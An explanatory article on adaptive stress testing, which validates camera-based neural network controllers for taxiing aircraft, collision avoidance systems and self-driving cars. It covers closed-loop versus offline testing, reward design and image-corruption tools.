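# Validating camera-based neural network controllers with adaptive stress testing

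## Camera-based controllers and the search for their failures

A camera-based controller is a neural network, sometimes followed by a simple control law, that turns camera images into steering or other commands for a car, aircraft or robot. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which developers fit to example data instead of writing rules by hand. No one can tell from those numbers how the network will respond to an unfamiliar image, so developers need other ways to find its failures.

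Adaptive stress testing (AST) runs the system in a simulator and uses a search algorithm to choose disturbances, which are changes to the image or the scene at each time step. The algorithm searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure, meaning a simulator state that breaks a stated safety requirement, such as an aircraft leaving its taxiway. Researchers first used AST in 2015 on collision avoidance software for aircraft, and later applied it to cars. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) then applied it to a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera.

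### From image to motion and back

The network turns each camera image into a command, either directly or by way of an estimate, and the vehicle moves. This movement changes the camera's position, so the network's output affects the next image it receives. This cycle is the closed loop, and it runs once per second in the taxiing simulation.

Designs differ in what the network outputs. In some, the network estimates interpretable quantities. For a taxiing aircraft, these are the crosstrack error (sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (angle away from the centreline's direction), which a short formula called the control law converts into a rudder command. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes similar designs for cars with more detailed output, in which the network labels every pixel of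 the image and conventional software makes the driving decision. In an end-to-end design, the network computes a steering angle directly from the image.

When a network estimates position, a tester can compare the estimate with the true value in the simulator and see whether perception or control went wrong. End-to-end models, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out, have no intermediate outputs to evaluate. The distinction is not sharp, though. Julian and colleagues trained their network to estimate position and heading, then combined it with the control law into a single network that maps images directly to rudder commands. They could do this because the network's last layer and the control law were both linear.

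### Why checking single images is not enough

The easiest way to test such a network is to run it on recorded images with known correct answers and measure its error on each. Engineers call this offline or open-loop testing because the network's outputs don't affect the next image.

Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second with its nose pointing one degree away from the direction of the centreline. It drifts sideways by about 9 centimetres each second, which would not look like a problem in any single image. After a minute of uncorrected drift, the aircraft is more than 5 metres off the centreline, but the error disappears if the next few images lead to a correction. A table of single-image errors looks much the same in both cases.

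Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found experimentally that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive. Across their 45 models, mean squared error correlated only weakly with success in closed-loop driving (a coefficient of 0.39). Mean absolute error and two other measures correlated more strongly, at above 0.6, but that is still a loose guide to whether a vehicle stays on the road.

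Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and closed-loop tests on three open-source steering networks, in more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Every large prediction error found offline also led to a severe safety violation in the closed loop, but many closed-loop violations occurred without a large offline prediction error, because errors cannot accumulate in offline tests. The researchers also looked for conditions in which offline tests could replace closed-loop tests, which take more resources, but found none where the two agreed with a probability above 71%.

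Newer networks also perform worse in closed-loop driving than on recorded frames. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested driving models on 269 road turns in three simulators built from real driving recordings. When four of the models each planned a turn from a single recorded frame, 86 to 95% of the plans succeeded under a strict rule. In the closed loop, the same models completed only 9 to 68% of turns, even under a more relaxed rule.

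In that study, the researchers drove each turn on one simulator from eight slightly different starts. The models corrected a three-degree heading offset introduced 25 metres before the junction by the time the car was 10 metres from it. Inside the junction, the failing drives drifted away from the passing ones. When the researchers rotated the car by four degrees at the junction entry, three controllers failed roughly a fifth to a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, and each failed only when the rotation was to one particular side. The harm an error does therefore depends on its timing and direction, and a test that scores images one at a time cannot measure the effect of either.

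### Evidence, proof and the size of an image

In *Software Testing and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) define validation as assessing how far a system meets its users' real needs. They distinguish this from conformance to a written specification, which can contain human mistakes. For a vehicle controller, validation means gathering evidence, mostly by testing, that the system behaves safely in its intended use. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. A proof covers cases that no tester thought of, but it applies only to that property and set, and the property can be the wrong one.

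Driving a lot, on roads or in simulation, and counting failures is a poor way to gather evidence when failures are rare. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), if the probability of a near collision between aircraft is one in a billion encounters, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulated encounters. Most of the computing time goes to encounters without a near collision.

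Tools can prove properties of neural networks, but for images the property is usually local robustness, which means that if no pixel of a given image changes by more than some small amount, the network's output changes by less than some other small amount. This property concerns a single image, so proving it doesn't establish how large a change in output the vehicle can tolerate, or what happens when a tolerable change recurs for twenty steps. Researchers have proved multi-step properties for controllers that take only a few numbers as input and whose surroundings can be modeled adequately. Julian and colleagues judge such proofs intractable for images in a complex environment.

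Camera-based controllers are hard to verify partly because there are so many possible images. The taxiing network receives images of only 8 by 16 pixels, but even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2 to the power 128 different images, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need around 10²² years. Verification tools avoid this by reasoning about whole regions of images at once, which makes robustness proofs around a single small image feasible. But a proof about the closed loop also needs a formula for which image comes next, and nobody has an exact one, because the next image depends on the vehicle's new position, the lens, sunlight, worn paint and puddles.

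A third approach is failure search, which is any method that picks test cases in order to find failures. It gives up both proof and random sampling. Because it does not try to cover every case, it can handle large simulators, but finding no failures does not show that none exist.

### Turning reinforcement learning around

AST is a failure search built on the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a sequence of decisions. The process consists of a state (where the aircraft is and which way it points), a set of actions (rudder left, rudder right), the probability of each next state, and a reward that scores each step with a number. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the aim is to find a policy that maximizes total reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms look for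 such a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator.

In AST, the learner controls the environment, whereas it would ordinarily control the aircraft and be rewarded for staying on the centreline. The aircraft's controller is finished and fixed, and is treated as part of the simulator. The learner's actions are disturbances, and it is rewarded when the system fails. The reward also penalises each step according to how unlikely the chosen disturbance is, which steers the learner towards more probable failures.

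This second part of the reward distinguishes AST from most failure search. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many domains a failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane too late for any controller to avoid a crash. A search that reports any failure at all will find many such cases, and engineers learn little from them.

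AST treats the simulator as a black box. It only needs to reset the simulation, advance it by one step, check whether a failure has occurred, and get the likelihood of the last disturbance. This makes AST easy to attach to existing software.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add that finding the most likely failure is useful because no other failure can be more likely. This bound applies to each failure separately, so many less likely failures can still add up to a large total risk. It also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they acknowledge that AST can settle on a local optimum (a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall) and that it needs accurate models of everything in the scene.

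### The ACAS X study

AST grew out of work on the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Large aircraft carry a device that tracks nearby traffic and, some 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or level off. The older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows hand-written rules and gives many unnecessary alerts in dense traffic. ACAS X replaces the rules with a large table that lists a score for each possible instruction in each situation. Katz and colleagues explain that its designers computed the table by solving a Markov decision process. AST also treats its search for failures in ACAS X as a Markov decision process.

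Lee and colleagues obtained prototypes of ACAS X from the US Federal Aviation Administration as compiled programs whose internal state was hidden. They therefore had the learner choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying them. Two aircraft, both with ACAS X, flew towards each other from realistic starting positions that were likely to lead to a conflict. The seeds determined how the simulated pilots flew when they were not obeying an instruction. The pilots responded perfectly to a first instruction after five seconds and to later ones after three. A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

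Eighteen of 100 searches with two aircraft found a near collision, as did 25 of 100 with three. Random simulation, given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, found none. The 18% is not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails in service, because the search steered encounters towards near collisions. In the other 82 two-aircraft searches, a near collision may have been impossible from the starting conditions, or the search may have missed it.

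The failures had recognisable causes, usually several at once. In some encounters the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot reacted, so an instruction to climb that was sensible when given now sent the lower aircraft up towards the other. In others a pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction, or dived suddenly at traffic that was about to pass safely below. Lee and colleagues think this last kind of failure is even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots get an early traffic warning that the simulator left out. The accuracy of a likelihood from AST depends on how accurately the disturbances are modelled.

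The search found a more important failure with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare geometries all three received conflicting messages and were then told to fly at the same climb rate, which gained them no vertical separation. The development team already knew of the problem and was working on it. The result is modest encouragement for the method, because the search found a real weakness without any knowledge of how the system works internally.

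Lee and colleagues also ran the search on two simulators side by side to look for encounters where one system fails and the other does not. In each direction, they used 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best flights from each, for a total of 27,000 flights. ACAS X failed where TCAS succeeded in 28 flights, and TCAS failed where ACAS X succeeded in 39. Some of the 28 failures result from a deliberate trade-off in ACAS X, which alerts later to spare pilots unnecessary alarms but sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Ordinary sampling gives better evidence of which system is safer overall. In 75 million simulated encounters, the rate of near collisions was about 17% lower with ACAS X. The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

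### From pedestrians to pixels

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) extended the method to road vehicles in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested a simple driving program in a car approaching a crosswalk. The search controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. Any collision counted as a failure.

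AST found collisions in all three scenarios, but in two of them the pedestrian was to blame for turning or walking into the car's path, and the designers learned nothing from those collisions. In the third scenario, the pedestrian started further back from the road. The most likely collision there required almost no disturbance, because a pedestrian who simply kept walking was hit. The program ignored pedestrians until they had stepped off the kerb, which left it very little time to brake. The researchers concluded that the definition of failure should cover only collisions for which the vehicle is responsible, and that this would require a formal model of blame.

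According to Katz and colleagues, others have since applied AST to flight management systems, autonomous driving systems and large language models. Camera images gave the learner far more numbers to choose than the crosswalk problem, which required six per pedestrian at each step. The raw view in the taxiing simulation is a colour image of 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and even the 8 by 16 thumbnail has 128. The space of possible disturbances grows exponentially with that count, so Julian and colleagues needed a way for the learner to change an image without choosing every pixel.

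## Defining the closed-loop test and what counts as failure

Before searching for image changes that lead to a failure, a tester must decide which software the test covers, how the search controls the simulator and which outcomes count as failures. Different choices can produce very different lists of failures from the same controller.

### Where the tested system ends

The narrowest test covers only the network, from the image to its estimate or steering angle. A wider one adds the control law, and the widest adds the rest of the vehicle's software, such as filters that smooth estimates over time and monitors that hand over control when they detect a problem. A filter can smooth away a single bad estimate, but small errors in detecting a car can grow in the software that predicts where that car will go (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, *How Do We Fail?*, 2022).

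Julian and colleagues tested the network together with its control law. The rudder command is 0.015 times the crosstrack error in metres plus 0.008 times the heading error in degrees, so errors in the network's two estimates can cancel. If its position estimate is off by 0.8 metres to one side and its heading estimate by 1.5 degrees to the other, the command is still correct, and a test of the combined system will not detect a problem. They also added the disturbances after shrinking the camera view to 8 by 16 pixels, so the test does not show whether a mark on real tarmac could produce the same small image.

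Some controllers have memory. Chauffeur, one of the three steering networks that Ul Haq and colleagues tested, computes each steering angle from the previous 100 images. What happens next then depends on those images as well as the car's position, so the simulator has to restore them whenever it returns to an earlier moment.

A narrow test boundary means each run needs less computation, but it leaves the effect of each failure on the full system untested. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested the component of an aircraft's navigation computer that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path, without the guidance software and autopilot that act on the path. Their search found thousands of faulty paths, but they note that engineers would have to run each one on the full system to learn whether it affects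 the flight.

### Four functions and a seed

AST controls the simulator through four functions. In the taxiing test they work like this:

- *Initialize* loads a starting state, such as an aircraft near the centreline.
- *Step* applies one disturbance to the camera image, lets the controller compute a rudder command and moves the aircraft forward by one second.
- *IsTerminal* returns true once the run is over, here when the aircraft is more than 200 metres down the taxiway. At 5 metres per second that takes about 40 images.
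- *IsFailure* returns true if the aircraft is more than 10 metres from the centreline.

The search also needs the probability of each disturbance. Moss and colleagues note that getting it can require access to the simulated environment's internals, even though the tested system stays a black box.

The choice of starting state matters because the reward scores only the disturbances and does not penalise an improbable start. Julian and colleagues started one search algorithm near the centreline and another from random positions up to 5 metres to either side, with heading errors of up to 20 degrees.

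When a simulator does not expose its state, as with the ACAS X programs, the learner chooses random seeds instead of disturbances. Lee and colleagues defined a version of *Step* for this case that takes a seed, samples the resulting disturbance, and returns that disturbance's probability, whether a failure occurred, and how close the run came to one. Replaying the seeds reproduces the run only if every random process in the simulator uses the seeded generator.

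If the search picks seeds uniformly at random, disturbances occur at the rates set in the disturbance model. But adjacent seeds, such as 41 and 42, can produce completely unrelated disturbances, so a learner that finds a damaging seed learns nothing about its neighbours. Julian and colleagues did not need seeds because they could control the image directly.

### From probability to reward

Call the disturbances in a run x₁ to xₙ, and the probability of each one p(x). If the disturbances are independent of each other, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of these numbers. AST looks for the sequence that maximizes

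p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ), on condition that the run ends in a failure.

A reinforcement learning algorithm can't work on this directly, because it adds up rewards instead of multiplying them and has no way to enforce a condition. Logarithms solve the first problem. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and since the logarithm always rises with its argument, the sequence with the largest sum also has the largest product. (Lee and colleagues credit the "convexity" of the logarithm for this step, but the property that matters is that it always rises.) A penalty for runs that end safely takes the place of the condition. The reward then has three cases:

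- log p(x) for each disturbance along the way,
- 0 when the run reaches a failure,
- −α − β × distance when the run ends without one.

Here α is a fixed penalty, "distance" measures how far the run was from a failure, and β is the weight on that distance. A failing run's total reward is therefore its log-likelihood, the sum of the logs, and a safe run's is its log-likelihood minus the penalty. Lee and colleagues do not grade failures by severity, so an aircraft 11 metres off the centreline counts the same as one 30 metres off. Once the search has found a failure, it looks only for more likely ones.

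Suppose a run lasts three steps and an aircraft fails if it reaches 5 metres from the centreline. At each step the controller halves the offset, and then a disturbance moves the aircraft left by 0 metres (none), 2 metres (mild) or 4 metres (strong), with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. Let α be 100 and β be 10, and let the distance be how many metres short of the 5-metre limit the aircraft is at the end of the run.

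| Disturbances | Probability | Log-likelihood | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, none, none | 0.729 | −0.3 | safe, ends at 0 m | −150.3 |
| strong, mild, none | 0.00081 | −7.1 | safe, ends at 2 m | −137.1 |
| mild, none, strong | 0.00081 | −7.1 | safe, ends at 4.5 m | −112.1 |
| strong, strong | 0.0001 | −9.2 | failure at 6 m | −9.2 |
| mild, strong | 0.0009 | −7.0 | failure at 5 m | −7.0 |

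Seven sequences lead to a failure. The most likely of them, "mild, strong", also has the highest reward, as intended. The same two disturbances in the opposite order do not cause a failure, because the controller halves the large offset before the small push arrives.

### Penalties and distances that mislead the search

If α is 5 and β is 0, the undisturbed run earns −5.3, which is more than the −7.0 earned by the best failure. The learner's best policy is not to disturb the aircraft, so the tester may conclude that the controller is safe. The penalty prevents this only if it exceeds the gap between the two log-likelihoods, which is 6.7 in this example.

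In a real test the gap can be much larger. Julian and colleagues say only that α and β are very large in practice, but their results allow an estimate of how large the penalty must be. In one search, the learner chose at each step between no disturbance and a fixed-strength disturbance in either direction. The failure it found took 35 steps and had a log-likelihood of about −216. The published figures imply that an undisturbed step contributes about −0.9, so 40 contribute about −37. If the penalty had been below roughly 180, the learner would have earned more by doing nothing than by finding the failure.

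The weight on distance can also be too small. With α back at 100 and β at 1, the undisturbed run in the example earns −105.3 and the near miss at 4.5 metres earns −107.6. Until the learner finds a failure, undisturbed runs score highest, so it moves away from the near misses it should explore. Moss and colleagues guarded against this by multiplying their distance measure by 100 to bring it into the same range as the log-likelihoods.

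A failure meant that the length of a turn in the computed flight path disagreed with the turn's angle and radius. The distance measure tracked how close this disagreement came to a threshold, but it was a noisy guide for the search. For about the first 500 of 5,000 runs, the search behaved much like random sampling. It then improved sharply and ended with 4,394 failures, compared with 5 for random sampling, although some of the 4,394 differ only slightly from one another.

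Moss and colleagues also wanted severe failures to score higher, so they added the severity to the log-likelihood and multiplied the sum by 100 whenever a run failed. The multiplication is a bonus only if the sum is positive. The sum is negative for a slight failure reached through improbable waypoints, and the run can then score far worse than one with no failure. Most of the failures they found seem to have been severe enough to avoid this, but Moss and colleagues warn that the reward may not suit other problems.

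Random sampling on the same budget is a sensible check. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2024 replication study, re-examined a method that combines reinforcement learning with another search technique and had reportedly beaten random search on a driving system. In the replication, reinforcement learning did no better than random test generation.

### Wrong position or wrong estimate

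The taxiing test defines failure by the aircraft's true position, which the simulator provides exactly. A tester could instead define failure as a large error in the system's estimate. Delecki and colleagues did this for software that detects and tracks other vehicles and predicts their paths. The software worked on recordings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and the search added simulated rain. They counted a failure when a vehicle's estimated position was more than 2 metres off, when the software lost track of the vehicle, or when all of its top five predicted paths ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle actually went. They ignored errors that occurred without rain.

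In heavy rain, the search had a failure rate of 51%, compared with 25% for random sampling. In a smaller experiment, deleting 15 laser points from the front of a car changed its estimated heading by almost 180 degrees.

This kind of test can use real sensor data because it is open-loop, meaning the recorded car follows its recorded route regardless of the software's estimates. For the same reason, the test can't show whether a wrong estimate would have caused a collision. Delecki and colleagues leave it to manufacturers and policy makers to decide how large an error should count as a failure.

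The taxiing control law shows how loosely the two kinds of failure can be connected. Suppose the network's heading estimate is always wrong by 5 degrees. The aircraft drifts until it is about 2.7 metres from the centreline, where the position term in the control law cancels the heading term, and then taxis straight on. A constant error would have to be nearly 19 degrees to hold the aircraft at the 10-metre limit, but smaller errors that change direction at the right moments could also take it there.

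### Do estimation errors predict vehicle failures?

To compare offline with closed-loop tests, Ul Haq and colleagues gave each scenario a pass or fail in both. In the closed loop, a scenario failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the lane centre. Offline, it failed if the average steering error was 2.5 degrees or more, because a car with that error at 30 kilometres per hour drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds, a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time. The 90 scenarios together covered every pair of values of 32 attributes, such as weather and road type.

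The offline and closed-loop verdicts disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of scenarios for the three networks. Across all three, 224 of 270 closed-loop runs failed, and the offline test caught only 74 of these failures. Only two runs failed offline but passed in the closed loop, and in both the road was too short for the car to drift past the limit. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

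However, these networks drove poorly. Their developers trained them on a single dashboard video, and the networks failed 83% of the closed-loop runs, which included simulated snow, rain and fog. An offline test could miss a quite different share of a better network's failures.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella reached a milder conclusion in 2023, after replicating an earlier comparison of this kind and adding a physical radio-controlled car. They found that failures on single images were consistent with closed-loop failures, both in simulation and on the physical car, when they looked at the stretch just before the failure, compared similar-looking images and used accurate labels. Some of the disagreement in earlier work may therefore come from how testers choose and label images. But testers need to know where a failure happened to find the stretch before it, and an offline test alone doesn't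 show that.

More recent studies compare whole driving models that plan a path. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five of them both offline and in the closed loop. VAD had the smallest offline error, but UniAD performed best in the closed loop, though it completed only 47% of its drives. The model with the largest offline error also performed worst in the closed loop.

Some offline measures seem to predict closed-loop driving much better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the scores of eight methods on NAVSIM, an offline benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. The distance between planned and recorded paths had a rank correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop driving, which was not statistically significant. A NAVSIM score that combines safety with progress along the route had a correlation of 0.90, although the two benchmarks still ranked some pairs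 of methods in opposite orders. Eight methods is a small sample, and a coefficient of −0.36 is compatible with a strong relationship or with none.

In that comparison, progress along the route was the best single predictor (0.83). Collision avoidance was a much weaker one (0.45), and the methods' scores on it were bunched near the maximum. *iPad* (2025) found a similar pattern across 20 versions of one model saved at different stages of training. Better offline collision scores even correlated with worse closed-loop driving. This may be because real drivers react to the car, while the vehicles in the offline test follow their recorded paths whatever it does.

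*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that offline measures often penalize a good manoeuvre because the recorded driver chose a different one. It also notes that closed-loop scores depend on details of the controller and the simulator, so they don't measure driving ability alone. It recommends using both kinds of test.

### Failures that no controller could avoid

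Some closed-loop failures reveal nothing about the controller. In the crosswalk study, the search produced collisions in which the pedestrian walked into the car. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) extended that scenario to two cars and two pedestrians and counted any approach within half a metre as a failure. In all 25 failures that the search returned with the usual reward, the front car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to it. The reward's distance term probably contributed, because it measured the gap between car and pedestrian and so rewarded the learner for walking pedestrians towards the car.

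Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. One uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules for deciding who is to blame for a collision. RSS computes a minimum safe distance from the speeds, response time and braking ability of those involved. Once a situation is unsafe both along the road and across it, each party has to respond in a specified way, for example by braking at a minimum rate. The researchers counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set fraction of the run.

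The experiment used one car and one pedestrian, with 1,000 sequences drawn from the trained learner for each reward. With the usual reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the RSS reward, the car had behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it, a weakness engineers can work on.

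The result depends on the values used in the rules. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car reacts without delay. At 11.1 metres per second, the safe distance to an obstacle in the road is then about 9 metres. A response time of one second would increase it to about 22 metres, which could change the verdict on the same drive. They advise choosing these values carefully in industrial use.

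The RSS reward also replaces the distance term with the fraction of improper steps, assuming that a run with more improper driving is closer to a blameworthy collision. As printed, the formula subtracts this fraction, which would steer the learner away from improper driving. This may only be a misprint, but the same sign error in working code would be easy to miss because the search would still run and might still find failures.

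The other change gives a bonus to failures whose paths differ from those already found. In the scenario with two cars, the search again returned 25 failures. Pedestrians still caused 15 of them, but in 4 the front car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in 6 the second car came too close to the first. This reward does not account for blame, so the search found the cars' mistakes only by looking for variety. Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes to future work.

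A car can follow every RSS rule, and so be blameless, yet still have a collision that a more cautious driver would have avoided. Comparing two systems, as Lee and colleagues did with ACAS X and TCAS, gives more direct evidence of avoidability, because if one system fails and the other handles the same encounter safely, the failure was avoidable. The comparison misses avoidable failures that both systems share.

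In the taxiing simulation, the disturbances change only the images, so a controller given the true position and heading should stay on the taxiway in every run. Every failure is avoidable in that sense, but no controller can steer by camera when a disturbance blacks out the image. What the tester can learn about the network from its failures therefore depends on how large a change the tester allows.

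## Choosing which image changes to search

Adaptive stress testing is practical only when it has few numbers to choose at each step. If each number can take three values, the six numbers that describe a pedestrian in the crosswalk study give 729 options per step, while the 128 pixels of the small taxiing image give about 10⁶¹.

Changing pixels at random is a poor way to explore so many options, because their effects on the position estimate mostly cancel out. Suppose each of the 128 pixels moves the estimate one unit left or right. The estimate moves 128 units if every pixel pushes it in the same direction, but typically only about 11 if each direction is random.

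Testers have the search vary a few numbers, which a fixed procedure turns into a changed image. The search can find only failures caused by changes the procedure can make, so a search over fog density will never find a failure caused by a skid mark.

### Four tests for a set of changes

A set of image changes is suitable for AST if it does well on four counts:

- **Occurrence.** A camera on this vehicle could record the changed image.
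- **Probability.** There is evidence for the likelihood that the test assigns to each change. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), testers can specify this distribution from expert knowledge or estimate it from data. It can also depend on the vehicle's state, since glare is likely only when the camera faces the sun.
- **Consistency.** The change persists and moves from frame to frame as its cause would. Dirt on the lens stays in one place in the image, while a puddle grows and slides downwards as the aircraft approaches.
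- **Size.** The search has few enough numbers to choose over the whole run.

Inconsistent changes also distort the likelihood. Suppose dirt lands on the lens at the start of one run in a hundred and stays there. A model that treats each step as independent, with a 0.01 chance of dirt at each, gives 20 dirty images in a row a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, when the true probability is about 0.01. AST would then discard this failure in favour of others that are far rarer in practice.

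No common type of image change does well on all four.

| Type of change | Occurrence | Probability | Consistency | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded pixel changes | Unknown for most patterns | Weak | Poor if each frame gets a new pattern | One number per step, with a solver |
| Blur, fog and other corruptions | Good for some, poor for others | Usually weak | Good if the effect persists | A type and a strength |
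| Scene parameters (sun, cloud, markings) | Good, within the renderer's limits | Good where records exist | Good | A few numbers per run |
| Physics-based sensor models | Good, within the model's limits | Good for given conditions | Depends on the effect | A seed and a few settings |
| Image generators and learned simulators | Needs checking | Weak so far | Improving | Few numbers, but slow to run |

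### Small changes to every pixel

Julian and colleagues let each pixel change by at most a limit, δ. For each image, a neural network verification tool looks for the pattern of changes within that limit that alters the rudder command the most. The stress-testing search chooses only δ and the direction in which to push the rudder command, so it picks one number instead of one for each of the 128 pixels.

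The density of each disturbance comes from a normal (bell-shaped) curve over δ, the size of the change, centred on zero, so small changes count as more likely than large ones. But the tool picks one particular pattern of each size, and most other patterns of the same size would do far less harm. The curve also doesn't match independent pixel noise. With 128 noisy pixels, the largest change in an image is typically about 2.8 standard deviations, and an image in which every pixel stays almost the same, which the curve treats as most likely, is extremely rare. The density is reasonable for ranking failures by the size of the change they need, but it doesn't estimate how often a camera would produce them.

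Julian and colleagues tested with altered images because real taxiways have skid marks, puddles and paint spots. But the tool's patterns don't have to resemble such marks. The tool computes a new pattern for every image, whereas a skid mark looks similar from one second to the next.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) offers a partial remedy for robots that navigate by camera. Its search optimizes each change over many scenes at once and favours image regions that consistently influence the controller. A pattern that does harm in many scenes can stay fixed while the robot moves, like dirt on a lens. This improves consistency but does not establish how likely such dirt is.

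### PerturbationDrive and its library of corruptions

A corruption is a standard image operation, such as blurring or adding fog, with a setting for its strength. Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026), in *PerturbationDrive*, describe a testing tool that intercepts camera images in a driving simulator and corrupts them before they reach the controller. It has three kinds of corruption:

- 38 static ones, which alter each frame separately. They include noise, blur, weather, distortion, shifts and rotations, drawn patterns, colour changes and style changes made by neural networks.
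- Dynamic ones, which carry over from frame to frame. Some overlay a video of rain, smoke or birds. Others simulate drops and snowflakes that stick to the lens, drift and slide off.
- Attention-guided ones, which alter only the pixels that matter most to the network. The tool finds these pixels with GradCAM, a method that uses the network's internal values, so the test no longer treats the controller as a black box.

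Three people set the maximum strength of the static corruptions by independently increasing each effect until they could no longer tell from the image how to drive. The maximum is just below that point, and the tool divides the range into five levels. This limit is a sensible guard against failures that no controller could avoid, but it doesn't establish that a camera could record the image. For example, a person can drive from an image with its colours swapped, even though no weather produces one.

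The tool has a greedy mode and a search-based mode. In greedy mode, it applies one corruption at the lowest strength, raises the strength until the car fails or the levels run out, then moves on to the next corruption. This takes few runs and finds the lowest failing level for each corruption on the chosen roads.

The search-based mode varies four parameters: the number of turns in the road, its average curvature, the type of corruption and its strength. By default, an evolutionary algorithm runs for 50 generations of 75 tests each, keeping the most promising tests and altering them to make new ones. It scores each test by the car's average and largest distance from the lane centre, the time until failure and whether the run failed. These scores ignore how likely the corruption is, so they do not favour a light mist over a bizarre colour change. Each test also keeps the same corruption type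 and strength throughout, whereas AST could choose a new disturbance at every step.

An evolutionary algorithm works best when neighbouring values have similar effects, but image corruptions such as snow, blur and zigzag lines have no natural order. Leonhard and colleagues tested 49 corruptions at five strengths on ten roads, a total of 2,450 scenarios, and ranked them by how much they degraded the driving of DAVE-2, a small end-to-end network. The order is specific to that network, so another controller might need a new one.

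### What the corruptions did to a driving network

The 2026 paper describes the tool but gives no failure counts. The main results come from *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025), an earlier study that used the same library. They trained DAVE-2 separately in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, and drove it on ten roads at five strengths of each corruption, so each percentage below is the share of 50 runs in which the car reached the end of the road in time.

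| Corruption | Udacity | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| False colours | 24% | 82% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Stronger contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Phase scrambling (a mathematical distortion) | 56% | 46% |
| Zigzag lines | 100% | 100% |

Without corruptions, the car completed every road in both simulators. The corruptions' order of severity was quite different in the two, so a ranking from one simulator is a poor guide to the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this is probably because the simulated cars move differently, since only Udacity models wheel grip. But each simulator also had its own trained copy of the network, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

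The study also tested a network that labels every pixel of recorded images. Scattered bright and dark pixels were among the most damaging corruptions for this network, lowering the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.66 to 0.41. With the same noise, the lane-keeping network completed 96% and 100% of its closed-loop runs. The networks and their tasks differ, but the result is another reason not to choose disturbances by their effect on single images.

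Lambertenghi and colleagues then tested whether training on artificially corrupted images can prepare a network for weather rendered by the simulator. After they trained DAVE-2 further on corrupted images, its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 35% to 78% in snow. It also rose from 64% to 78% in clear weather, so part of the gain probably came from the extra training roads. The largest reported gain was from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, but the 5% looks like a misprint for 50%. The paper lists seven failures for the original network in that condition, and the other percentages fit a test on 14 roads.

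### Corruptions that change during a run

AST needs corruptions that can change over time, with a probability for each change. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with both. The benchmark applies one of seven corruptions to the images that a controller uses to move a simulated body. At each step, the current corruption has a 0.8 probability of continuing, and otherwise one of the other six replaces it. The strength also changes by small random amounts within a narrow range.

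A tester could use this model directly in AST. Keeping the current corruption adds log 0.8, or about −0.22, to the log-likelihood, while switching to a particular new one adds about −3.4. The search would therefore penalize frequent switches much more than persistent disturbances.

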